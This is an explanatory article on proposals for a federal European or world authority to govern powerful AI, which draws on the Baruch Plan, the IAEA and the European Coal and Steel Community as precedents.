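# Proposals for a federal European or world body to govern powerful AI, and what the history of regional integration says about them

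## What a federation is, and why AI has revived the idea

A federation is a union in which a central government has its own constitutional powers over citizens, while the member states keep the rest. Switzerland, the United States, Canada and Australia are federations, and each began with separate communities that gave some of their powers to a common government. Plans for a federation of Europe or the whole world are centuries old, and most were meant to prevent war. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe hand their right to make war to a permanent congress, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. In 2025 and 2026 a number of writers and politicians revived the idea, arguing that separate states cannot govern powerful artificial intelligence, and that Europe, a group of democracies or the whole world needs a common authority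 with powers over security and AI.

### From treaty to federation

Authorities shared by several states differ mainly in who makes the decisions and whether a member can refuse to follow them. Suppose a company is training a very capable AI model, and governments elsewhere come to believe the model will be dangerous and want the training stopped. Who may order that, and who can refuse, depends on the kind of arrangement the states have made.

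| Arrangement | Who may order the run to stop | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty: a written promise between states | Only the government of the country where the data centre stands | That government, at the price of breaking its promise |
| Intergovernmental body: governments decide together | The governments jointly | Usually any one of them, including the host |
| Confederation: a union of states that act together by agreement and keep final authority | The common council, acting through the host government | The host government, by blocking the decision, ignoring it or leaving the union |
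| Supranational body: an institution whose decisions bind members without the consent of each one | The institution itself, within the fields its treaty covers | No member lawfully, though the host still commands the local police |
| Federation | The central government, which can address the company directly | Neither the company nor the member state, if the constitution makes the matter a federal one |

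A veto is a single member's power to block a decision that requires unanimity. A competence is a field in which a treaty gives a union the power to act. Real institutions seldom fit one row of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) lists six typical marks of a confederation, including a right to leave, vetoes on many issues and a centre without its own taxes or elections, but a union may have only some of these.

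NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, is a plain intergovernmental body. Since 1949 its members have made decisions only by consensus, without voting, in every committee up to the North Atlantic Council at the top. If the data centre stood in an allied country, that country could block a common decision by withholding its agreement.

The United Nations is harder to classify. Every state has one vote in its General Assembly, but on peace and security the Assembly can only make recommendations. The Security Council has much stronger powers on paper. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out its decisions, and once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can call on them to cut trade and communications with a state, or it can use force. The Charter's protection for a state's domestic affairs does not apply to such enforcement. In law, the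 Council could declare a training run a threat to the peace and require the host state to end it. This would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes recommending a peaceful settlement but may vote on enforcement, so the United States or China could veto an order against a data centre on its own soil.

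The European Union combines features from several rows of the table. It may act only where its member states have given it the power to do so. In most of those fields the Council, where national ministers sit, decides by qualified majority (normally 55% of the member states with 65% of the population), and the decision binds even governments that voted against it. Citizens elect the European Parliament, which makes law together with the Council. All this resembles a federation, but the treaty leaves national security as the "sole responsibility of each Member State", and a member may leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts today's Union as a confederation with several federal elements. In the data centre example, much would depend on how lawyers classified the order. A majority could impose it on an unwilling host as a product safety rule for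 the common market, but the host would have a good treaty argument for refusing if the order were a matter of national security.

Switzerland's cantons formed a confederation until 1847 and, after a short civil war, a federation from 1848, though the country's official name is still the Swiss Confederation. Under Article 3 of the federal constitution, the cantons remain sovereign except where the constitution limits them (Constitute Project, *Switzerland 1999 (rev. 2014)*, 1999). Article 49 gives federal law precedence over cantonal law and requires the federal authorities to ensure that cantons comply (droit-bilingue.ch, *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation*, 1999). If the Swiss gave the federal government power over AI training, it could order a company in Zurich to stop training a model, and the canton could not lawfully prevent it.

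### Where the data centres are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Several of the companies that build it are trying to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do, though some authors define it differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

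All of this takes compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that one data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (the H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia), supplies them with 170 megawatts of power and cost $6.4 billion. The site has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A site of this size is hard to hide, and Epoch worked partly from satellite images. A finished model, however, is a file that people can copy, so would-be regulators take a particular interest in the training run, which happens before there is anything to copy.

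Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is rising, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) puts it at 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. The chips come mostly from Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

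Of the leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The writer Dror Poleg charted data from Epoch's database of notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

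Europe has very little of the computing power used for AI. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together contain less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic cluster in Indiana. A federal Europe that hoped to govern frontier AI might therefore have complete authority over its own territory and still find few of the important training runs there. To influence the others, it would need leverage over American and Chinese companies, such as control over access to its market or over equipment they cannot buy elsewhere.

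### The case for a common authority

The basic argument starts from the fact that harm from AI crosses borders. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, while two countries largely control the infrastructure behind it (GZERO Media, *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, 2026). A model trained in one of them could help somebody on another continent make a chemical weapon or attack a power grid. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues conclude in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it, because a dangerous system can come from abroad.

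A government that sees the danger still has a reason not to act, because a rival may not slow down. Suppose that two leading states would each rather both slow down than both race. Whether a promise to slow down is enough depends on what each would do if it were sure the other was keeping its word. If each would then be tempted to race ahead for military or commercial advantage, they face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, and the promise is worth little unless somebody enforces it. If each would keep its word as long as the other did, they face an assurance problem and need a trustworthy way to check on each other. Inspectors can provide that without any government above the states.

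The evidence is mixed on whether states face a prisoner's dilemma over AI, though people who want a strong common authority tend to assume they do. Ho and colleagues observe that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, and they expect this pressure to grow, but they also think the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of the major powers. Checking compliance would be hard in either case. American export controls are meant to keep the best chips out of China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. But those controls are imposed against China's wishes, and an inspectorate that both sides had invited in would start from a better position.

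The older argument for federation is about enforcement as well. The thirteen American states that broke with Britain had a confederation whose centre was too weak to enforce laws, organise defence or protect trade between them. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended the proposed constitution of 1787 in *The Federalist Papers*. Hamilton and Madison wanted central decisions to apply directly to individuals and a central power to enforce them. They distrusted vetoes, which they thought led to "tedious delays; continual negotiation and intrigue; contemptible compromises of the public good". By their reasoning, an authority that wants to stop a training run should be able to order the company to stop without going through the company's government.

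These premises alone fall well short of making the case for a federation for AI, and many people who accept them do not support one. Ho and colleagues, who include researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sketch four international institutions: a panel to establish a scientific consensus, a body to set safety standards, a partnership to spread access to AI and a joint research project on safety. The standards body might one day monitor compliance. None of the four would govern citizens or companies as the Swiss federal government governs those in Zurich.

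### The case against

Critics doubt that states would ever create such an authority. Jean-Jacques Rousseau admired the logic of Saint-Pierre's plan but thought no sovereign would agree to it. He wrote that only a revolution could bring about a European federation, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. A milder, modern version of this objection is that such an institution would need decades to mature, which is too late if AI becomes dangerous within a few years. European states have been pooling powers since 1951 and still have not pooled national security.

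The other worry is that such an authority, if created, would become despotic. Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a universal monarchy would be a soulless despotism that ended in anarchy. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the American constitution, feared that a remote central government would gradually take over the powers of the states. A body able to shut down data centres anywhere would give great power to whoever captured it, and if it covered the whole world, no outside power could resist it and people would have no other country to flee to. The danger grows if the authority also builds advanced AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having founded one.

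Hamilton and Madison replied to the Anti-Federalists that it was a mistake to withhold power from the centre in a field such as defence, and better to make the centre safe through rules on who sits in it and how they get there. They also argued that a large union is harder to capture than a small one because its members check each other. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, likewise disputes that a world government would lead to global tyranny. These replies have some force, but mutual checks work only if members keep enough strength of their own to resist the centre. The American states of 1787 had militias, while members of a union whose centre alone possessed the most advanced AI might have nothing comparable.

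Thomas Hobbes objected instead that a government over governments is unnecessary. He thought people need a state because life without one is miserable, but a world of many states is tolerable because each protects its own subjects. Leagues between states, in his view, are useful for as long as they last. Powerful AI would weaken this objection more than the others, because states may be unable to protect their subjects if a model trained abroad can do great damage at home.

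### A federal Europe, a coalition or a world body

People who call for a common authority over AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does little to support another.

A federal Europe would build on a union that already has a parliament, a court and a body of shared law. Its members would have to transfer further powers to it, above all over defence and foreign policy. It could grow as new states joined, a process called accession, but it would not include the United States or China.

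A coalition of willing states could start sooner because it wouldn't have to wait for reluctant ones. It might include the United States, or it might consist of middle powers (states other than the US and China with a useful position in AI, such as Japan, the UK or the Netherlands). Coalitions can have very different aims. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want democracies to pool their energy, capital and supply chains to build data centres faster than authoritarian states. Their plan aims to win the AI race and doesn't require an authority that could order anyone to stop.

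Only a world body could bind both of the countries that produce the most powerful AI systems. It would need their consent, and they would probably ask for a veto like the one they have in the UN Security Council.

### What a precedent can show

Supporters of all three usually point to Europe, where six states, most of which had recently been at war with one another, placed their coal and steel under a common authority in 1951. A single case like this can refute a sweeping claim, such as the claim that states never give up control of an industry vital to war. A well-documented case also shows how an agreement came about, including who proposed it, who paid for it and what the reluctant governments got in return.

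A handful of cases is too few to establish how often states succeed in creating a common authority. Even if each attempt had only a 37% chance of success, three attempts would all succeed about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is roughly 0.05). This calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but the European ones were closer to one experiment with several parts. The same six governments negotiated the Coal and Steel Community, the European Defence Community (which failed) and the atomic energy community Euratom between 1950 and 1957, under American military protection and with the Soviet Union as a common adversary.

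It is also hard to say what has kept the peace in Western Europe. France and Germany have not fought since 1945, and the common institutions probably deserve some of the credit, along with American troops, nuclear weapons and thirty years of rapid growth. Historians cannot measure how much each contributed, because there is no second Western Europe that had the troops and the growth but not the institutions.

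## The 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic energy and the calls to repeat it for AI

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic plant in the world, and America would then give up its bombs. The Soviet Union did not accept it, and both countries went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons. The plan is probably the closest that great powers have come to putting a dangerous technology under a world body. Some people who want such a body for AI have reused the plan's name.

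### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how the world could use atomic energy without making bombs. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, needed a plan to present to the commission. A committee led by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to propose one. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. They finished the proposal in under eight weeks.

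In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues rejected the simplest plan, a treaty banning the bomb with inspectors to check compliance. Plants that produce fuel for electricity can also produce explosive for bombs, so any country with an atomic industry would have been close to a weapon. Inspectors would also have had to outguess engineers who knew the plants better.

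The consultants preferred to take the dangerous work away from countries altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would mine and refine all the uranium and run every plant able to produce bomb material. It would also do research, including on explosives, to understand the technology at least as well as any country trying to cheat. Countries could keep safer activities, such as medical research and power stations running on fuel treated to make it useless for bombs. No such treatment exists, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), but people believed in it at the time. This division of labour would have made cheating easier to spot, because inspectors who found an enrichment plant run by anyone other than the Authority would not have had to establish its purpose to know it was a violation.

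The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. If the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants in its territory, no country would gain a large advantage over the others.

The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages, starting with raw materials, then production plants, and finally explosives. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and the committee stressed that the plan did not require it to stop at the outset.

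### What Baruch proposed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He kept their proposed Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added penalties for violators. The consultants' report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on penalties, according to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

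Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the Commission on 14 June, described a process that would have run roughly as follows:

1. States agree on a treaty that defines the Authority's powers and the stages by which it takes over.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
3. It takes over the management of every plant able to make dangerous amounts of bomb material, and it licenses and inspects less dangerous work.
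4. Penalties come into force for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating material for one or seizing a plant that belongs to the Authority.
5. Once all this is working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of the ones it has and hands over the rest of its knowledge.

Baruch wanted to deny the permanent members of the Security Council a veto over punishments for atomic offences. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for long debates. The delegates received the speech warmly, but many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

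This Authority would have had unusually strong powers for a supranational body, because it could have run plants inside a member state. But it would have had no army, so punishing a great power would still have meant other great powers going to war with it.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order of Baruch's. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone had inspected Soviet laboratories.

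The Soviet position softened over the autumn. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the delegation, warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses documents from Stalin's files to show that in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. By late December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. Kihss (1946), in a report for the *New York Herald Tribune*, described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left.

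The Commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

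### Why the plan failed

Kihss's report gives the impression that the plan failed because of the veto. Several Americans thought at the time that Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by declaring war, whatever the voting rules were. He was right that a voting rule could not restrain a great power. But the rule still mattered to Moscow, because the Soviet Union had only one reliable friend among the twelve members of the Commission and could expect to lose most votes, including those on punishment.

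Wallace had a stronger objection to the order of the stages. He wrote that the Soviet Union had two bargaining cards: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to show both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Gromyko's sequence had the opposite flaw. A perfectly fair sequence may not have existed, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed Soviet targets to them.

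The best explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is probably that Stalin wanted a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945, and he was hostile to foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. A recollection that old is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time.

American support was also shallow. The army was shrinking, and many officials saw the bomb as their main defence against a Soviet invasion of Europe. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon, so he saw little to gain from a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, and that better diplomacy would not have saved it. They think success might have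 required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, or two superpowers of equal strength.

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's interest. That is too general, because six European governments gave up sovereignty over coal and steel in 1951, five years after the Baruch Plan. But they were allies under American protection, and the agreement gave none of them the chance to destroy another.

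### What the IAEA can and cannot do

The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. Five years later, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the agency as much weaker than the authority Baruch wanted. Its mandate is to help countries use atomic energy for peaceful purposes and to check that they do not divert nuclear material into weapons.

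The IAEA's inspection powers grew slowly. As Belfield (2024) recounts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency had no model agreement for fuller inspections until the early 1970s. By then it had the support of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose members may not export nuclear material to a country without IAEA safeguards. The agency now has 178 member states. Its inspectors visit plants, measure nuclear material and interview staff.

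The IAEA does not run the world's atomic plants and cannot close one. Euratom, a regional body that six European states agreed to create in 1957, does formally own its members' bomb-grade material. When the IAEA finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can report the matter to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch tried to remove still applies. The agency reported North Korea in 1993, but the country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it.

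Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. Inspections are probably part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme. Signore Galilei suggests that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. The nuclear record supports this, at least for restraining countries that do not yet have the technology, though the IAEA never disarmed the superpowers.

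### A constituent assembly for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, an activist who heads the Trustless Computing Association, wants to try the more ambitious plan again and promotes it through the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. He thinks the negotiators of 1946 were wrong to require every great power's consent from the beginning.

He takes his alternative from American history. In 1786 delegates from five states met at Annapolis and called for a larger convention, which wrote the federal constitution the following year. The existing Articles of Confederation required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment. The convention ignored this rule and declared that its constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it.

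In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, Guerreschi and Savio propose that as few as seven diverse states begin a similar process for AI. These states would agree on how to elect a constituent assembly, a body that writes a constitution, and would invite others to join. The assembly's charter would take effect once 65% of the participating states had ratified it. In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, Guerreschi adds that richer, more populous and more powerful states should have more votes, at least until poorer countries catch up in literacy and internet access.

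The assembly would create a federal organisation with the power to ban unsafe AGI. According to Guerreschi's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, one of the organisation's first tasks would be to define "safe AGI" by setting an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. It would also use public and private money to build a shared laboratory, which would aim to lead the world or at least keep level with the leaders. Members and their citizens would share the profits.

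The laboratory in some ways reflects Oppenheimer's idea that a controlling authority must know more than the people it controls. But it would also have a large research programme on superintelligence, in case it had to build it before a rival did. If it were racing its rivals, it would find it harder to persuade them to slow down.

Funding is another difficulty. In 2024 Guerreschi estimated that the organisation and its laboratory would cost $15 billion or more in the long term. At the price Huawei paid for its data centre in Inner Mongolia, $15 billion would buy about a sixth of the capacity of the world's largest site, leaving nothing for staff or electricity.

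### A great power that stays out

If no state has a veto at the drafting stage, none can stop the others from writing and adopting a charter. This helps, since many proposals are abandoned before anyone drafts them, but a charter binds only the states that ratify it.

The ratification of the US Constitution is a less encouraging precedent than it looks. Virginia, the most populous state, helped to lead the effort from the start. The last holdout, Rhode Island, was tiny and depended on trade with its neighbours, and it ratified in 1790 after the Senate had voted to cut off that trade. In AI, the likely holdouts are the strongest countries. If every country except the United States and China joined, the organisation would cover only about 18% of the AI compute added since 2022.

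Guerreschi also points to the International Criminal Court, which a small coalition of campaigners and states such as Trinidad and Tobago helped to create. By 2024, 124 states had joined. But this example works against him, because the United States, China and Russia have all stayed outside the court, and the United States has imposed sanctions on some of its judges.

He accepts that the superpowers must eventually take part, and he suggests several ways to bring them in. States that join early would get economic advantages. Members such as Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands, which supply essential parts of the chip industry, would give the group bargaining power. Using chip suppliers in this way is his most promising idea, and it resembles the reasoning behind the proposed computing-power authority modelled on the Coal and Steel Community. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its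 defence, so using its chip factories against the United States would be very risky.

In the June 2024 version, the United States and China may join only together. This addresses a real fear, since neither would want to be the only one under restraint. It would also give each superpower a veto over the other's membership, in place of a veto over the drafting of the charter.

A charter without the superpowers might still give them a ready-made text to adopt if a disaster changed their minds, or help smaller states bargain together. It would not solve the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, which was getting rival superpowers to agree.

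### An "IAEA for AI"

Belfield's plan is more modest and relies more on controlling chips. It has four parts. National regulators would require companies to report very large training runs in advance (the usual threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> calculations) and later to show that they were safe. An International AI Agency would align the national rules and monitor compliance, first by remote checks on the chips and eventually by inspecting data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries would sell advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project with companies.

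Belfield's agency could use access to chips to put pressure on a country such as Saudi Arabia that wanted to build large data centres without adequate rules. New generations of chips arrive so quickly that a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long, and many steps in chip production have only one to three suppliers in the world. By comparison, each item of nuclear equipment under export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers.

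The agency would have much less influence over the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Belfield expects it to begin with American allies and without China, which already has reason to make its own chips or smuggle them in. The United States would help decide who gets chips, and the other members would find it hard to deny it any. Belfield also counted on American reporting rules that rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

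As another incentive, Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could refuse to import AI from places that an international body had not certified, much as they refuse flights from countries that fail aviation standards. This could affect American companies, which sell worldwide, if enough large markets took part and were willing to go without the best models.

### Critics of the nuclear comparison

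Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics in this literature object that AI has uses throughout the economy and that private companies develop it, whereas governments built the bomb. Software is also harder to detect and measure than uranium. AI has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima that would convince governments of the danger, and it changes faster than international institutions usually can.

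Belfield answers the point about software by having inspectors monitor training runs instead of finished models. This is a good answer as long as dangerous models need enormous training runs. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. In four years, a much smaller company may therefore be able to train a model that only a giant company can train today, and a fixed threshold for inspection would miss it. Controls on chips are also of limited help once somebody has released the model itself.

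The objection that an AI agency would move too slowly is harder to answer. The IAEA took about thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would agree on its own model around 2040.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear rivals have a natural place to stop, because a country that is certain it can retaliate after an attack gains little from more bombs. AI has no obvious equivalent, so a government that is ahead may always see a reason to keep going. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers have reached such an understanding about AI.

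Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful without providing a model to copy, because people can use it to identify designs that are likely to fail, such as those that lock in one country's lead. This seems right, and by that test both the Baruch Plan and a chip agreement run by American allies look unattractive from Beijing.

### The talks in late 2026

World leaders are discussing much weaker arrangements than any of these. On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN's existing AI bodies could not supply that oversight. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel writes assessments and the Dialogue brings governments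 and others together to talk, but neither can make binding rules.

Two weeks before Guterres spoke, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Guerreschi hopes to begin with a slightly larger group of countries that is missing the same powers.

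After a summit in September, the American government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963, which required neither side to give up any weapons. Washington and Moscow signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests a few weeks after that agreement, so small steps of this kind can come before larger ones.

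Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

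## The European Coal and Steel Community, 1951 to 2002

The European Coal and Steel Community put the coal and steel industries of six countries under one executive, the High Authority, which could tax and fine companies without going through national governments. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed its treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951, less than five years after Baruch's speech. The Community was the first of the institutions that grew into the European Union, and it is the model for the proposed computing-power authority.

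### Why six states agreed

Tanks, ships and guns needed steel, and steelworks ran on coke, a fuel made from certain kinds of coal. Much of Western Europe's supply lay in the Ruhr, a region of western Germany that French and Belgian troops had occupied in 1923. Germany produced 38% of Europe's steel in 1938. After the Second World War the Allies restricted its output, and by 1949 its share had fallen to 18%.

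In April 1949 the United States, Britain, France and the Benelux countries founded an International Authority for the Ruhr to supervise the region's coal and steel. It restrained only Germans, and West Germany, founded a month later, wanted to be rid of it. The United States was also planning to free West Germany from most outside control. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) concludes that the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed the Community to keep Germany from regaining sole control of its industry.

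France also needed the coal. Jean Monnet, who directed the country's recovery plan, wanted to expand its steel industry, which did not have enough coke of its own. In June 1947 more than 71% of France's imported coal came from the United States. French steelmakers wanted Ruhr coal on the same terms as their German competitors. In early 1950 the Allies were deadlocked over the Ruhr, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *America’s role in the creation of Europe’s postwar prosperity*, and Monnet drafted a plan to end the deadlock. Schuman announced it on 9 May.

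In the European Union's text of the *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, Schuman proposed to place all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation open to other European countries. He said this would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible", and called it a first step towards a European federation. His plan would not change who owned the companies, so it was less drastic than the one Oppenheimer and his colleagues had written for uranium.

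For Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, the main attraction was equal status. The High Authority would bind French and German companies equally, and the Allies dissolved the Ruhr Authority in 1952. West Germany was therefore giving up powers it did not yet fully have. Poelmans's *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries Under the ECSC* describes the main aim as preventing German coal and steel from ever regaining their pre-war capacity. Some French officials surely hoped for that, but the treaty set no ceiling on German output and committed the Community to expanding production.

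Italy and Belgium negotiated five years of protection for their industries, and German and Dutch mines paid a levy that went mostly to Belgian mines.

American support made this easier. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, welcomed the plan within days. American officials pressed the Ruhr's industrialists to accept limits on their cartels, and Washington lent the High Authority $100 million in 1954. The presence of American troops in Germany also gave France less reason to fear German recovery. Britain, the largest coal producer in Western Europe, refused in June 1950 to commit to a supranational authority before negotiations began, and the six went ahead without Britain.

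### How the High Authority worked

The High Authority had nine members, with no more than two from any country. The governments chose eight, who elected the ninth. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951, published in English by CVCE) barred members from taking instructions from any government and allowed decisions by five votes.

The treaty created a Council with one minister from each state. Schuman had not mentioned such a body, but the Dutch insisted on one, as Alter and Steinberg recount. The High Authority could use some of its powers alone but needed the Council for others.

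| Power of the High Authority | Role of the Council | Largest penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a levy on production | Consultation; a two-thirds majority for a rate above 1% | A 5% surcharge for each quarter's delay |
| Forbid agreements to fix prices or divide markets | None | Usually twice the turnover in the products concerned |
| Approve or undo mergers | Help with the general rules only | 15% of the value of the assets |
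| Set minimum prices in a crisis | Consultation | Twice the value of the illegal sales, or four times for a second offence |
| Impose production quotas in a glut | Assent by majority | The value of the excess production |
| Share out supplies in a shortage | A unanimous decision; failing that, the High Authority decided | Twice the value of the goods withheld or diverted |

Monnet drafted the treaty with shortages in mind, and it gave the High Authority much more freedom in a shortage than in a glut. If coal ran short and the ministers could not agree, the High Authority shared it out, but it needed the Council's assent to limit output when there was too much.

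Assent normally required the votes of four of the six ministers, including one from a country that produced at least 20% of the Community's coal and steel by value. Only France and West Germany produced that much. If the ministers split three against three, a proposal could still pass if both countries voted for it.

An Assembly of 78 members, mostly drawn from national parliaments, could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote, though it never did. A Court of seven judges heard appeals from governments and companies. It could annul a decision that broke the treaty but could not normally replace the High Authority's economic judgement with its own.

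If steelmakers secretly agreed to divide the market, the High Authority could demand their records, declare the agreement void and fine them. The companies had a month to appeal, but they normally had to comply in the meantime. Their governments could also appeal but had no veto. The High Authority had no police, so it relied on national authorities to collect fines from companies that would not pay.

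### The coal crisis of 1959

The Community's first great crisis was a coal glut, as cheap oil and American coal took customers from European mines. By spring 1959, according to TIME's *Western Europe Old Habits*, the Ruhr had more than 14 million tons of surplus coal and Belgium had 7 million, and 20,000 miners had lost their jobs. The High Authority asked the Council to agree that there was a "manifest crisis", the condition for imposing quotas under Article 58.

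The ECSC High Authority set out its plan on 11 May in *Propositions de mise en oeuvre des articles 58, 74 et 95* (1959). The controls on coal would last six months, starting on 1 June. They were based on a production forecast of 242.4 million tonnes for the year, of which West Germany would mine 146.5 million, France 58.3 million and Belgium 25 million. Each mining company would receive a limit on what it could sell from new output and old stocks, and would pay $5 for every tonne above it. Governments would hold imports to a rate of 17.4 million tonnes a year.

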